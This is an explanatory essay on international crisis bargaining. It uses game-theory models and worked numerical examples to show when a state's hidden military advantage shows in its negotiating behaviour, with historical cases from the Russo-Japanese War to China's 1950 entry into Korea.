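# Whether a Hidden Capability Lead Shows in Bargaining, and How Observers Infer Power from Negotiating Behaviour

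## What is a hidden capability lead, and how could it affect bargaining?

A hidden capability lead is a military or technological advantage that its owner knows about and its rival does not. Capability here means what a party could do if talks failed, above all its chance of winning a war. The lead might be a weapon the rival has never heard of, or an army that has improved faster than outsiders realize. A hidden lead can be large or small.

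When states bargain over territory, arms and trade, force remains possible. A capability lead that everyone can see should shift the terms, since both sides can work out who would probably win a conflict. When the lead is hidden, only the state that holds it knows that the terms should shift. That state may press harder or carry on as before. Its rivals see only its negotiating posture, which is the visible pattern of its demands, concessions, delays, threats and tone.

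The owner of a hidden capability often has little choice about keeping it secret. The Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* uses the term "clandestine capabilities" for military assets that work only while they stay secret. A method of tracking enemy submarines, for example, is worth less once the enemy knows to look for a way around it. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) describes a trade-off between signalling such a capability for political advantage and concealing it to keep it useful in war. Green and Long add that a rival will not be impressed by a capability it never learns about.

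### War payoffs and the room for a deal

Most of the theory starts from Fearon (1995), *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is costly, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon examines why they sometimes fail to do so.

Fearon gives the example of two players dividing $100. They can keep any split they agree on, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking the whole pot. Fighting is worth $30 to each player on average (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less than that. But any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than a fight.

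That $30 is each player's war payoff, the amount a party expects to get, after costs, if bargaining fails and it fights. It is also the least the party will accept in a deal. Economists use the wider term "outside option" for whatever a party gets without a deal, whether or not anyone fights.

Now let the prize be worth 1, and let side A win a war with probability p. If war costs A an amount c_A and costs B an amount c_B, the war payoffs are:

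A: p − c_A

B: 1 − p − c_B

Both sides prefer a peaceful deal to war if A's share lies within the bargaining range, between p − c_A and p + c_B. This range exists whenever war costs something, provided that the two sides can divide the prize finely enough and neither is risk-seeking.

A known lead raises the whole bargaining range. Suppose war reduces each side's expected payoff by 0.1. If everyone knows that A would win with probability 0.4, A's share should fall between 0.3 and 0.5. If everyone knows the probability is 0.8, it should fall between 0.7 and 0.9. Neither side has a reason to fight in either case. But suppose the true probability is 0.8 and B is sure it is 0.4. B will give up at most 0.5, and A will take no less than 0.7. A deal giving A between 0.7 and 0.9 would still be better for both than war, but B believes it would be worse for B.

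### Why the stronger side cannot simply say so

In this last case, A's chance of winning is private information, which means that A knows it and B does not. Fearon thinks B's ignorance is not enough to explain the war. Both sides would gain by avoiding war, so A should tell B the truth and B should raise its offer.

But a weak A would tell B the same thing. States want to avoid war, but they also want good terms, and a reputation for strength helps them get those terms. If B made better offers to anyone who claimed to be strong, every version of A would make the claim and B would learn nothing from it. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk because making them carries no direct penalty, whether they are true or false. Fearon proves that in a simple game of this kind, announcements do not change the demand or the risk of war (setting aside equilibria in which the side making the demand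 randomises).

A state may also have the opposite incentive, to understate its strength, because a rival who learns of an advantage can prepare for it. This incentive matters more for hidden leads. Fearon conceded that nobody had yet worked out a theory of it, and offered a case instead.

On the eve of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side about an even chance if it attacked at once. These estimates cannot both be right, since the two chances of victory add up to more than 1. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in Northeast Asia, and it knew better than any European power how well its reformed and little-tested army could fight. Its secret was that it was a good deal stronger than Russia supposed, which does not mean that it was stronger than Russia.

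During 1903 the Japanese repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria. The Tsar and his advisers made no real concessions, believing that Japan was weaker and would have to settle for less. Japan could not talk them out of this belief, because the Russians had no reason to trust boasts about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. The Russians probably could not have learned of their mistake from the offers themselves.

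### One offer, two types

A small example shows when a hidden lead becomes known. The prize is still worth 1, and the cost of war is still 0.1 for each side. A is either weak, winning with probability 0.4, or strong, winning with probability 0.8. Game theorists call these possibilities A's types. A knows its type, but B knows only that A is strong with probability q.

A's war payoff is 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. B's war payoff is 0.5 against a weak A and 0.1 against a strong one. B makes a single offer, and A either takes it or fights. We assume A takes any offer that at least matches its war payoff.

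Only two offers make sense for B, 0.3 and 0.7. An offer below 0.3 leads to war even if A is weak. An offer between 0.3 and 0.7 gives a weak A more than it needs without satisfying a strong one, and an offer above 0.7 is more than even a strong A needs.

| B offers A | If A is weak | If A is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A accepts, B keeps 0.7 | A fights, B expects 0.1 |
| 0.7 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 |

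The low offer is therefore worth 0.7(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.7 − 0.6q to B. The high offer is worth 0.3 for certain, so B does better with the low offer when 0.7 − 0.6q > 0.3, or q < 2/3.

If B thinks the probability that A is strong is below 2/3, it offers 0.3. A weak A accepts and a strong A refuses, so B learns which type it faces. Here the types separate, meaning that they behave differently. If B thinks the probability is above 2/3, it offers 0.7 and both types accept. The types then pool, meaning that they behave alike, and the lead stays hidden. Each outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone.

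A strong A gets 0.7 whether B is cautious or greedy. It would also get 0.7 if B knew everything, so hiding the lead adds nothing to the lead's value. The secrecy helps a weak A when B suspects it is strong, because A then gets 0.7 although its war payoff is only 0.3. B loses when it makes the low offer to a strong A, since it expects 0.1 from the war and could have had 0.3 from a deal. In that case, B learns about the lead only through the war.

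The example simplifies Fearon's model and makes the secret a state's chance of winning, whereas in his worked case it is the state's cost of fighting. In both, the more the uninformed side tries to keep, the greater the risk of war.

It also depends heavily on the rule that B makes one offer and bargaining then ends. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008), in *Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, show that under other procedures the sides may reach agreement after some delay instead of going to war. Delay can also convey information. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, treats strikes and other damaging delays as ways for an informed party to make itself believed, since holding out, unlike talking, hurts the party that does it.

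### Signals that a weak side would not copy

Holding out in this way is a costly signal, an act too expensive or risky for a weak type to copy. Fearon's other examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public threats that would embarrass a leader who backed down.

Slantchev (2014) gives a numerical example in *National Security Strategy*. A challenger can leave things as they are, for a payoff of 0, or escalate a crisis, and it gains 10 if the defender gives way. Suppose escalation reduces a tough challenger's payoff by 5 and a weak one's by 11. A weak challenger would end up with −1 even if the defender gave way, so it does not escalate, while a tough one would end up with 5. A defender who sees escalation can therefore be certain that the challenger is tough, and gives way without a war.

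If the weak type's cost of escalation falls from 11 to 7, a successful bluff yields 3, so weak challengers sometimes bluff and escalation no longer proves that a challenger is tough. Unless the defender initially thought the challenger was very likely to be tough, it resists with probability 3/20. If escalation had no cost, that probability would be 1/2. An imperfect signal therefore still lowers the risk of war.

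Signals of this kind are useful to a state that wants its rival to know it is tough, but a state with a hidden lead may not want this. Slantchev remarks that states rarely reveal capabilities outright, because revealing them without using them gives the opponent time to find a counter. In the one-offer example, a strong A also gains nothing by signalling, because B, once convinced, would offer 0.7, which is no more than A expects from fighting.

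### Resolve and skill are different things

Resolve is how much loss or risk a party will bear rather than give way. It is easily confused with capability because both make a party harder to coerce. The difference matters because, as Fey and Ramsay (2011) explain in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, a party's hidden resolve affects only its own payoff from war, while its hidden capability affects both sides' payoffs by raising its chance of winning and lowering its opponent's.

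If the weak A, which has a 0.4 chance of winning, does not mind the costs of war at all, its war payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.4, while B's stays at 0.5. B can keep the peace by offering every A 0.4, and prefers that to fighting.

Peace is harder to guarantee when the hidden information is about strength. To rule out war, B must give the strong type at least 0.7, and the weak type can get the same by behaving like the strong one. That leaves B with at most 0.3. If B fought without knowing A's type, it would expect 0.5 − 0.4q, which is more than 0.3 whenever q is below 1/2. So if B thinks a lead is less likely than not, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that when each side's strength is hidden from the other and the costs of war are low enough, every procedure that leaves both sides free to fight carries some risk of war.

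Negotiating skill is a third, separate factor. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, warned that strength, wealth and even intelligence are not reliable advantages in bargaining, and can be handicaps. His example is a man who would pay $20,000 for a house. The man makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and lets the seller know. The seller can now take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer is no richer and values the house just as much, but his commitment gets him a lower price, which an observer might attribute to a better alternative elsewhere.

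Patience works in a similar way. Muthoo describes a seller who would accept £50,000 for a house and a buyer who would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally patient, they will probably settle at £60,000. If the buyer is desperate and the seller is in no hurry, the price may approach £69,000.

### Does the lead change behaviour, and can anyone tell?

The first question is whether a hidden lead changes how its owner bargains. The one-offer example gives a mixed answer, since a strong A refuses a low offer but accepts a high one, as a weak A would. Muthoo gives another reason to doubt that it does. Suppose the seller who expects £60,000 receives a fixed bid of £59,000 from someone else. The bid changes nothing, because the seller's threat to take it would not be credible. Only a bid above £60,000 would change the price. By the same logic, a state that already expects half the prize may gain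 nothing in bargaining from a hidden lead that raises its war payoff from 0.3 to 0.45. There are also general proofs about how stronger types must fare, but a stronger type can do better without visibly demanding more.

An observer who sees a change in behaviour may still be unable to trace it to the lead, though Churchill thought he could when he remarked on Truman's manner at Potsdam in 1945. In the example this is easy, because only strength could make A refuse. It becomes much harder with a third type. If B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is weak in the ordinary way, a 30% chance that it is weak but indifferent to the costs of war, and a 10% chance that it is strong, B's best offer is still 0.3, which both the cost-indifferent type and the strong type refuse. After a refusal, the probability that A is strong rises from 10% to only 25%, so A is more likely to be the cost-indifferent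 type.

Real negotiations have many more than three types, and talks can fail even when neither side has secrets. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, even when each knows exactly how strong the other is. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads.

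Fearon noticed a problem with inferring an opponent's strength from its bargaining posture. If private information about capabilities were often important, leaders who met unexpected firmness should sometimes conclude that they were less likely to win a war than they had thought, and diplomatic records should contain examples of this reasoning. He knew of no clear instance in any international crisis, although leaders revise their views of an opponent's resolve all the time.

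## Must the side that is secretly stronger demand more?

When B made the only offer, a strong A refused 0.3 and accepted 0.7, and only the refusal distinguished it from a weak A. Under a different procedure, A might make the demand itself, or the two sides might trade proposals for months. In *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Banks (1990) proved two results that hold under any procedure, provided that one side has private information about what it would gain from war. As the informed side's war payoff rises, the probability of war does not fall, and the terms that side gets in a settlement do not get worse.

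### The proof

A weak A can always imitate a strong A by making the same demands, waiting as long and walking out at the same moment. B cannot tell the types apart, so it will respond to both in the same way. In equilibrium, neither type can gain by imitating the other.

Let w be the weak type's war payoff, r the probability that its bargaining ends in war, and s the share it gets on average if it settles. The capitals W, R and S stand for the same things for the strong type. Imitation gives a type the other's risk and the other's share, but it keeps its own war payoff, because copying a strong army's diplomacy does not make a weak army any better. Neither type gains by imitation if:

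Strong A: RW + (1 − R)S ≥ rW + (1 − r)s

Weak A: rw + (1 − r)s ≥ Rw + (1 − R)S

Each line has a type's own expected payoff on the left and its payoff from imitation on the right. Moving the terms with a war payoff to one side and the settlement terms to the other gives:

Strong A: (R − r)W ≥ (1 − r)s − (1 − R)S

Weak A: (1 − r)s − (1 − R)S ≥ (R − r)w

The settlement terms are identical in the two lines, so (R − r)W must be at least as large as (R − r)w. Subtracting one from the other leaves:

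(R − r)(W − w) ≥ 0

Since W is greater than w, R cannot be less than r. With the example's war payoffs of 0.7 and 0.3, the condition is 0.4(R − r) ≥ 0. Intuitively, a risk of war is less bad for a strong A than for a weak one, so if a gamble is worth taking for the weak type, it is also worth taking for the strong type.

The result for settlement terms needs one more assumption, that nobody has to accept less than they expect from fighting. If the weak type's share s is below W, the strong type would never settle for it, so whenever the strong type does settle, S is at least W and therefore larger than s. If s is W or more, subtract W from both sides of the strong type's original condition:

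(1 − R)(S − W) ≥ (1 − r)(s − W)

The strong type settles no more often than the weak type, so 1 − R is no larger than 1 − r. The inequality can then hold only if S is at least s.

A strong A can get a better settlement than a weak A only by running a greater risk of war. If the two types run the same risk, and that risk is below 1, the conditions above reduce to S ≥ s and s ≥ S, so their settlements are identical.

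All of these inequalities are weak, meaning that they allow equality. Banks's theorem therefore permits pooling, in which stronger and weaker types bargain in the same way, as well as separation. When the types pool, their bargaining does not reveal the lead.

The proof also does not depend on why W is high, so even when types separate, B cannot tell whether the other side has a secret weapon or is indifferent to the costs of war.

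### What happens when A makes the demand

A now makes a single demand, and the two sides go to war if B refuses it. B's war payoff is still 0.5 against a weak A and 0.1 against a strong one.

In one equilibrium the strong type does demand more. A weak A asks for 0.5, and B accepts. A strong A asks for 0.9, which would leave B with 0.1, exactly what it would get from the war. B is therefore willing to refuse at random, and it does so two times in three. (B takes any demand between 0.5 and 0.9 as coming from a weak A and refuses it.)

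That risk is just high enough that a weak A gains nothing by bluffing. If it asked for 0.9, it would get 0.9 a third of the time and a war worth 0.3 the rest of the time, an average of 0.5, which is the same as it gets by asking for 0.5. A strong A averages about 0.77 from the high demand, which is better than the 0.7 it would get by fighting.

But the same game has other equilibria. Suppose B already thinks there is a 75% chance that A is strong. B then expects 0.2 from a war, so it will accept a demand for 0.8 if both types make it. Both types prefer to make the same demand, because the strong type gets 0.8 for certain, slightly more than it would get by making a different demand from the weak type, and the weak type gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. Whether a lead produces a larger demand therefore depends on what B expects as well as on the lead.

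### Strength shows in who refuses

Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, get a sharper result by considering only procedures with no random events and equilibria in which neither side randomises as B did in the last example. Each type is then certain either to settle or to fight.

All types that are certain to settle must get the same terms, because if one got more, the others would copy its behaviour without risking war. Above some level of strength, those terms are worse than fighting, and every stronger type refuses them. This is the same pattern as in the response to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, however long and complicated the talks were.

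This makes a hidden lead hard to find by comparing agreements, because among states that sign, a much stronger one gets the same terms as a slightly stronger one. Observers have to infer strength from refusals instead, and in these models a refusal means war.

Fey and Kenkel also show that if the uninformed side could choose the procedure, it could do no better than to issue an ultimatum. Many other procedures do equally well and carry the same risk of war, so if states choose well, crises with ultimatums should be no more likely than others to end in war. In data on international crises, Fey and Kenkel found that ultimatums had a slightly negative and statistically insignificant relationship with escalation to war. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, since governments may send ultimatums mainly to opponents they expect to give way.

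The result assumes that nothing the parties do in the talks changes what either would get from war. This excludes surprise attack, where the outcome depends on who breaks off talks and when. The assumption could also fail for a secret weapon, because a demand that alerts B to the weapon could reduce its value. A strong side may therefore have reason to bargain as if it were weak.

### Why hidden strength is harder to settle than hidden costs

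If only the costs of war are secret, an arbitrator can always prevent war. Fey and Ramsay describe one who offers each side a share equal to its publicly known chance of winning. If everyone knows that A would win with probability 0.4, the arbitrator proposes 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. War would give each side the same amount on average, less its costs, so both accept the proposal no matter what those costs are. Fey and Ramsay's example of this kind of uncertainty is Britain in the 1930s, which was fairly well informed about German armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go.

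When strength is secret, the arbitrator has no agreed estimate of each side's chance of winning to work from. Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with the months before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Egypt and Syria were sure that Israel would defend itself but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

Whether any procedure could guarantee peace depends on the sum of the chances of victory that the strongest type of each side expects. If that sum exceeds 1 by more than the combined costs of war, no procedure can guarantee peace. Otherwise, at least one can.

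The running example fails this test whenever B thinks a lead is less likely than not. If B puts the chance at 25%, the total is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which exceeds 1 by more than the combined costs of war, 0.2. An outside power could make a guaranteed peace possible by adding 0.1 to the prize, enough to give A its 0.7 and B the 0.4 it expects from war.

If peace is guaranteed, an observer also can't infer a state's hidden strength or costs from the terms. Every type must expect the same share, because types expecting worse terms could otherwise imitate the others without risking war. So a secretly strong state can expect to do better than a weak one in the same position only if the bargaining carries some risk of war.

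When both sides have secrets, as rivals usually do, only part of Banks's theorem holds. A stronger type still never does worse overall. If each side is hiding its strength, the weakest types never fight and the strongest always do, but Fey and Ramsay cannot guarantee that the risk of war rises steadily for the types in between. If each side is hiding its costs of fighting, they also cannot guarantee that a side more willing to fight gets better terms.

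### What a large demand can convey on its own

Trager (2013) argues in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* that Fearon's result about cheap talk depends on B keeping the whole gain from avoiding war. In Fearon's game, once B knows A's type, B offers exactly A's war payoff, so A has no reason to be honest. If the two sides share that gain, a state that would accept a compromise may do best by asking for one.

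In Trager's model, a state makes a costless demand, the target chooses a settlement, and the state then decides whether to fight. The settlement can give the state only a quarter, half or three quarters of the prize. In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the target would concede three quarters to avoid war, a 40% chance that it would concede at most half, and a 40% chance that it would concede neither. A demand for three quarters therefore succeeds 20% of the time, and a demand for half 60%. If a demand fails, the target offers only a quarter.

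On a scale where complete victory is worth 1, a state that would never fight values the three settlements at about 0.76, 0.87 and 0.94. It gets an average of about 0.80 by demanding three quarters and about 0.83 by demanding half, so it demands half. But a state that considers even half worse than war gains nothing by demanding half, so it demands three quarters. The target can therefore be sure that a state making the larger demand would fight for it, even though making the demand carries no penalty in itself.

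Two conditions have to hold for this to work:

- Both sides must share in the gain from avoiding war. This is likely when a dispute has only a few practical outcomes, or when both sides have to carry out the agreement.
- A larger demand must be less likely to succeed, even when the target believes the threat behind it. If the target were very likely to give in, states that would settle for half would demand three quarters too.

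Trager finds this reasoning in diplomatic records. In 1859 Austria demanded that Piedmont disarm and rejected a compromise under which Austrian troops would also withdraw from the border. Piedmont was much more likely to accept the compromise than the original demand, so Austria's refusal to compromise suggested that it was ready to fight for all of it. Lord Loftus, the British ambassador in Vienna, concluded that there was no hope of Austria agreeing to the compromise.

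Observers can read concessions in the same way. In 1870, after Prussia had captured Napoleon III, France listed what it was willing to give up, and the British ambassador concluded that France would yield almost anything except territory. But France was already visibly losing, so it is hard to know how much observers learned from the list. The examples show diplomats drawing inferences from demands, but not how often those inferences are right. Trager also accepts that Loftus probably had other reasons for his view too.

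The types in this model differ in how they value a compromise, and everyone knows each side's chance of winning, so a large demand signals resolve rather than a hidden lead in capability.

### Does holding out show strength?

In ordinary trade, refusing to settle for a while can show strength. Suppose a machine is worth £100 to a keen buyer and £50 to a reluctant one. The price is £60 today and will be £40 next month, and waiting a month halves the value of any gain. The keen buyer gains £40 by buying now and the equivalent of £30 by waiting, so he buys now. The reluctant buyer would lose £10 by buying now and gain the equivalent of £5 by waiting, so he waits. The seller can therefore infer that a buyer who waits is the reluctant one.

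Fey and Kenkel explain why this does not apply to hidden military strength. The machine is worth different amounts to the two buyers, but a given share of territory is worth the same to a weak A as to a strong A. The two types of A differ only in what they would get from war. If waiting for a better settlement is worthwhile for the strong type, it is worthwhile for the weak type too. And if the strong type is going to fight eventually, it should fight at once, since waiting lowers its payoff.

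Without that difference, the model has no delay. The weaker types accept the first offer and the stronger ones fight. Fey and Kenkel note that Powell found much the same in 1996, in a model where the sides take turns making offers and can leave the talks. The sides in that model exchange very few offers before bargaining ends, so B has little chance to learn A's strength by starting low and raising its offer step by step.

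Leventoglu and Tarar found delay without war, but observers learn nothing about A from it. As Fey and Ramsay describe Leventoglu and Tarar's peaceful equilibrium, either both types of A accept the opening offer, or both reject it and make the same counteroffer, which the other side accepts.

Holding out is more informative when each extra day brings a risk of disaster. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study a confrontation in which each party decides how long to hold out before conceding. A party that concedes before disaster strikes gets 1, a party that wins gets 1 plus a private stake, and both get nothing if disaster comes first.

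Parties with higher stakes hold out longer, sometimes much longer. If stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formula implies that a party with a stake of 0.5 concedes once the accumulated chance of disaster reaches about 18%, while a party with a stake of 0.9 holds out until it reaches about 75%.

There are no armies or offers in this model, and disaster is equally bad for everyone. Persistence therefore reveals how much a party wants to win, but not how well it would fight. An observer would need some reason to think the stakes were ordinary before treating a long refusal as evidence of a secret lead.

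### When mobilising changes the balance

All the results so far take each type's war payoff as fixed. In Slantchev's (2005) model, from *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, states instead choose how many forces to mobilise during the crisis. Mobilising costs money whether or not war follows, but it also raises a state's chance of winning, so a state partly chooses its own war payoff.

In one worked example a defender holds a territory worth 0.6 to it. A challenger values the territory at somewhere between 0 and 1, and only the challenger knows the figure. The defender mobilises forces costing 0.25. What happens next depends on the challenger's valuation:

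| Challenger's valuation | What it does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | Does not mobilise | Peace, and the defender keeps the territory |
| 0.36 to 0.55 | Mobilises enough to fight | War |
| Above 0.55 | Mobilises forces costing 0.50 | Peace, and the defender gives way |

As the challenger's valuation of the territory rises, the probability of war goes from 0 to 1 and then back to 0. A challenger that values the territory at 0.45 would lose by spending 0.50 to make the defender give way. It does better to mobilise forces costing about 0.08 and fight for a one-in-four chance of winning. A challenger that values the territory at 0.6 still gains after spending 0.50, so it mobilises the larger force and the defender gives way without a fight.

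The most determined challengers in this example make the largest preparations and never fight, so an observer cannot reliably judge a state's determination by its readiness to go to war. The example does not directly show what a secret weapon would do, because these challengers differ in how much they want the territory.

Mobilisation can also hide differences between challengers. When Slantchev raises the challenger's cost of war from 0.01 to 0.35, the defender mobilises much less, and every challenger with a valuation of 0.33 or more mobilises forces costing 0.33. Those with valuations below 0.42 are bluffing, since they would back down if the defender resisted. The defender still gives way because only about 13% of the challengers that mobilise are bluffing. It never learns whether the one it faced was bluffing.

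### When there are options short of war

Banks's theorem also assumes that a dispute ends in either a peaceful settlement or war. But states can impose sanctions, launch cyberattacks, arm rebels or bomb a single site. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram, 2023) calls such limited measures "hassling" and shows that they can reverse both parts of the theorem.

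They begin with two small games. In each, a challenger does something harmful, such as building a weapon, and the defender can accept it, hassle or go to war. The defender's payoffs are:

| | Accept | Hassle | War | Defender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, weak defender | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | War |
| Game 1, strong defender | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Hassle |
| Game 2, weak defender | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Hassle |
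| Game 2, strong defender | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | War |

In Game 1 the strong defender would do better in a war than the weak one, but only the weak one goes to war. The strong defender's advantage is even more useful in a limited operation than in a war. In Game 2 whatever makes the defender better at war makes it worse at hassling, and the strong defender gets 0.4 while the weak one gets 0.5.

The original proof fails at the step where the settlement terms cancelled out. They cancelled because a given settlement was worth the same to both types. When a settlement follows a bombing raid, a state's payoff also includes its losses from the raid, which may differ between a strong state and a weak one.

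If the secret advantage helps in war but makes limited operations harder, or helps with both but adds more to the war payoff than it saves on limited operations, stronger types are still at least as likely to fight as weaker ones. If it saves more on limited operations than it adds to the war payoff, stronger types are no more likely to fight, and may be less likely.

Of two types that both avoid war, the one that hassles more gets the better settlement, because otherwise it would have no reason to hassle more. A state whose secret strength is useless for anything short of war may hassle less than a weaker state would, and so settle for less. Kenkel and Schram suggest that warships built for major naval battles may be poorly suited to low-level confrontations at sea.

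Their main historical example is Israel's 2007 strike on a nuclear reactor that Syria was building. Israel had discovered the reactor in 2006, and its leaders saw it as a threat to the country's existence. Israel also had a secret electronic means of disabling Syria's air defences. On the standard theory, a state with so much at stake and such an advantage should have been especially likely to go to war. Instead, Israel used the advantage to get aircraft through to the reactor, destroyed it and stopped there.

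One case cannot show how common this is, and Israel has not disclosed exactly how the electronic attack worked. But Kenkel and Schram list cyberattacks, drones, electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons among the capabilities that can serve in both a conventional war and a limited strike. The theorem predicts only that a stronger state will be no less ready to fight, and even that can fail when the secret lead is in capabilities like these.

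## When does it pay a strong side to bargain as if it were weak?

If A is strong, it wants B to think so while they bargain. But if they end up fighting, A would rather B had thought it was weak, because B would then have called up fewer troops.

Slantchev (2010) models this conflict in *Feigning Weakness*. In his model, unlike in Banks's theorem, A's war payoff depends partly on what B infers from A's demand.

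### A modest demand from a strong state

As before, A makes a single demand, and war follows if B refuses it. But B can now arm before the fighting starts, which means paying for extra forces. Suppose A's chances of winning are:

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| Weak A | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Strong A | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Surprise is worth 0.3 to a strong A, the difference between fighting an unarmed B and an armed one.

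Each side still loses 0.1 if there is a war, and B loses another 0.15 if it arms. Arming improves B's chances by only 0.05 against a weak A, which is too little to make up for that 0.15, but by 0.3 against a strong A, which is enough. If B thinks A is strong with probability q, the average improvement is 0.05(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.05 + 0.25q. This exceeds 0.15 only when q is above 0.4, so B arms only then.

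B's beliefs also determine how much it will concede. If B is sure that A is weak, it expects 0.5 from war and accepts any demand up to 0.5. If it is sure that A is strong, it would arm and expect 0.25, so it accepts demands up to 0.75. At the threshold of 0.4, B expects 0.34 whether or not it arms, and accepts demands up to 0.66.

Now suppose B starts out thinking that A is equally likely to be weak or strong. Slantchev's model then has what he calls a feint equilibrium:

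- A weak A demands 0.66.
- A strong A demands 0.66 two times in three, and 0.75 the rest of the time.
- B always accepts 0.66. It refuses 0.75 about 26% of the time, and arms when it does, because only a strong A would ask for so much.

When B sees the modest demand, its estimate of the chance that A is strong falls from 50% to 40%, just low enough that B does not arm. A strong A does equally well with either demand, since asking for 0.75 also yields 0.66 on average, given that A sometimes has to fight a prepared opponent. A weak A would average only about 0.62 from the larger demand, so it does not bluff.

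In this example the strong A never uses its surprise, because B always accepts the modest demand. A gets good terms without any risk of war. A strong A would do slightly better if B refused, because a war against an unprepared B is worth 0.7 to it.

### The conditions for a feint

Write s_n and s_a for a strong A's chance of winning when B does not arm and when it does, w_n and w_a for a weak A's, k for the cost of arming, and C for the two sides' combined costs of war. B's threshold for arming is then:

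q_a = [k − (w_n − w_a)] / [(s_n − s_a) − (w_n − w_a)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. Slantchev's conditions for a feint equilibrium are:

- Arming must be worthwhile against a strong A but not against a weak one, so k must lie between w_n − w_a and s_n − s_a.
- B's initial estimate that A is strong must be above q_a.
- If q_a is no higher than q_d = (s_a − w_n − C)/(s_n − w_n), it must also be at least q_d × C/(C + s_n − s_a).

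The last condition applies when a strong A would rather fight even an armed B than settle for the modest demand. A would then make that demand only if B might refuse it. In the example, q_d is negative, so the condition does not apply.

A strong A can gain from a modest demand that lures B into a war unarmed. In one example, a strong A wins with probability 0.9 against an unarmed B and 0.7 against an armed one, while a weak A wins with probability 0.2 and 0.15 respectively. Arming reduces B's payoff by 0.11, and war reduces each side's by 0.05. B still gains from arming before a war only if the probability that A is strong is above 0.4, but the modest demand is now only 0.53. If B always accepted it, a strong A would do better by fighting an armed B, for an expected payoff of 0.65. In one equilibrium, however, B refuses the modest demand half the time and fights unarmed, which gives a strong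 A 0.85. A strong A that makes the modest demand therefore averages 0.69.

This result may be fragile. Slantchev also analyses a version in which both sides choose how hard to fight, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Surprise still helps a strong A in this version. Suppose a strong A gets as much fighting power for its money as B does, and a weak A gets only a tenth as much. A strong A then expects 0.25 from war when B knows it is strong, and about 0.44 when B thinks it is equally likely to be strong or weak. But Slantchev found feints in this version only where B always accepts the modest demand. He suspects this is due to the particular formula for victory.

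### When feints are likely

If B's initial estimate that A is strong is p, a strong A feigns weakness with probability:

(1 − p)q_a / [p(1 − q_a)]

The more B already suspects that A is strong, the less often a strong A can make the modest demand without making B suspicious enough to arm. In the first example, this frequency falls from 67% when p is 0.5 to 22% when p is 0.75. Slantchev's commentary seems to describe this effect the wrong way round.

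Feints also become rarer when surprise is more valuable. If a strong A's chance against an unarmed B rises from 0.8 to 0.9, surprise is worth 0.4 instead of 0.3. But B now has more to lose by being unprepared, so it arms once it believes the probability that A is strong exceeds about 0.29. With p at 0.5, the probability of a feint falls from 67% to 40%.

The condition that p must be above q_a matters most for a well-hidden lead. If B thinks there is only a 20% chance that A is strong, the feint equilibrium does not exist. Slantchev describes a different equilibrium for this case, in which a strong A always demands 0.66. A weak A usually demands 0.5 but copies the larger demand 37.5% of the time. B refuses 0.66 about 44% of the time and then fights without arming. Slantchev finds this equilibrium somewhat artificial, because B has to reject every demand above 0.66 outright. Still, the result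 suggests that a strong state whose rival suspects little can ask for more than a weak state usually would without losing its surprise.

Slantchev thinks feints are harder for democracies because open debate tends to show whether a leader is willing to fight. But his argument is about hiding resolve, and a democracy may still be able to hide a weapon.

### China in Korea, 1950

Slantchev developed the model to explain how China entered the Korean War. In September 1950 General Douglas MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, and the United Nations forces under his command routed the North Korean army. The US government then had to decide whether to send troops across the 38th parallel to unify Korea, and to judge whether China would fight to stop them.

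American officials looked for the preparations China would have to make if it seriously meant to intervene. According to Slantchev, they saw no large force crossing the Yalu River into Korea, no air-raid precautions in Beijing and no mobilisation of the economy. China had also failed to intervene just after Inchon, which seemed the best moment to do so. On 3 October Zhou Enlai, the Chinese foreign minister, told the Indian ambassador that China would send troops if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. MacArthur's intelligence staff thought such threats were probably "diplomatic blackmail", according to *The Big Question*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history of the war.

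On 15 October 1950 MacArthur told President Truman that China could get only 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu. About 120,000 were already across, crossing or on their way to the river. The Chinese troops marched at night and hid during the day, and their code names made armies look like much smaller units. They attacked in late October, then broke off contact in early November, and American worries faded. The CIA's *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (1950), an estimate dated 8 November, put Chinese strength in North Korea at 30,000 to 40,000.

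When MacArthur launched what he expected to be the final offensive on 24 November, his headquarters estimated that there were at most about 70,000 Chinese troops in Korea. There were about 300,000. The Chinese attacked within days, and over the next two months the UN forces retreated some 200 miles.

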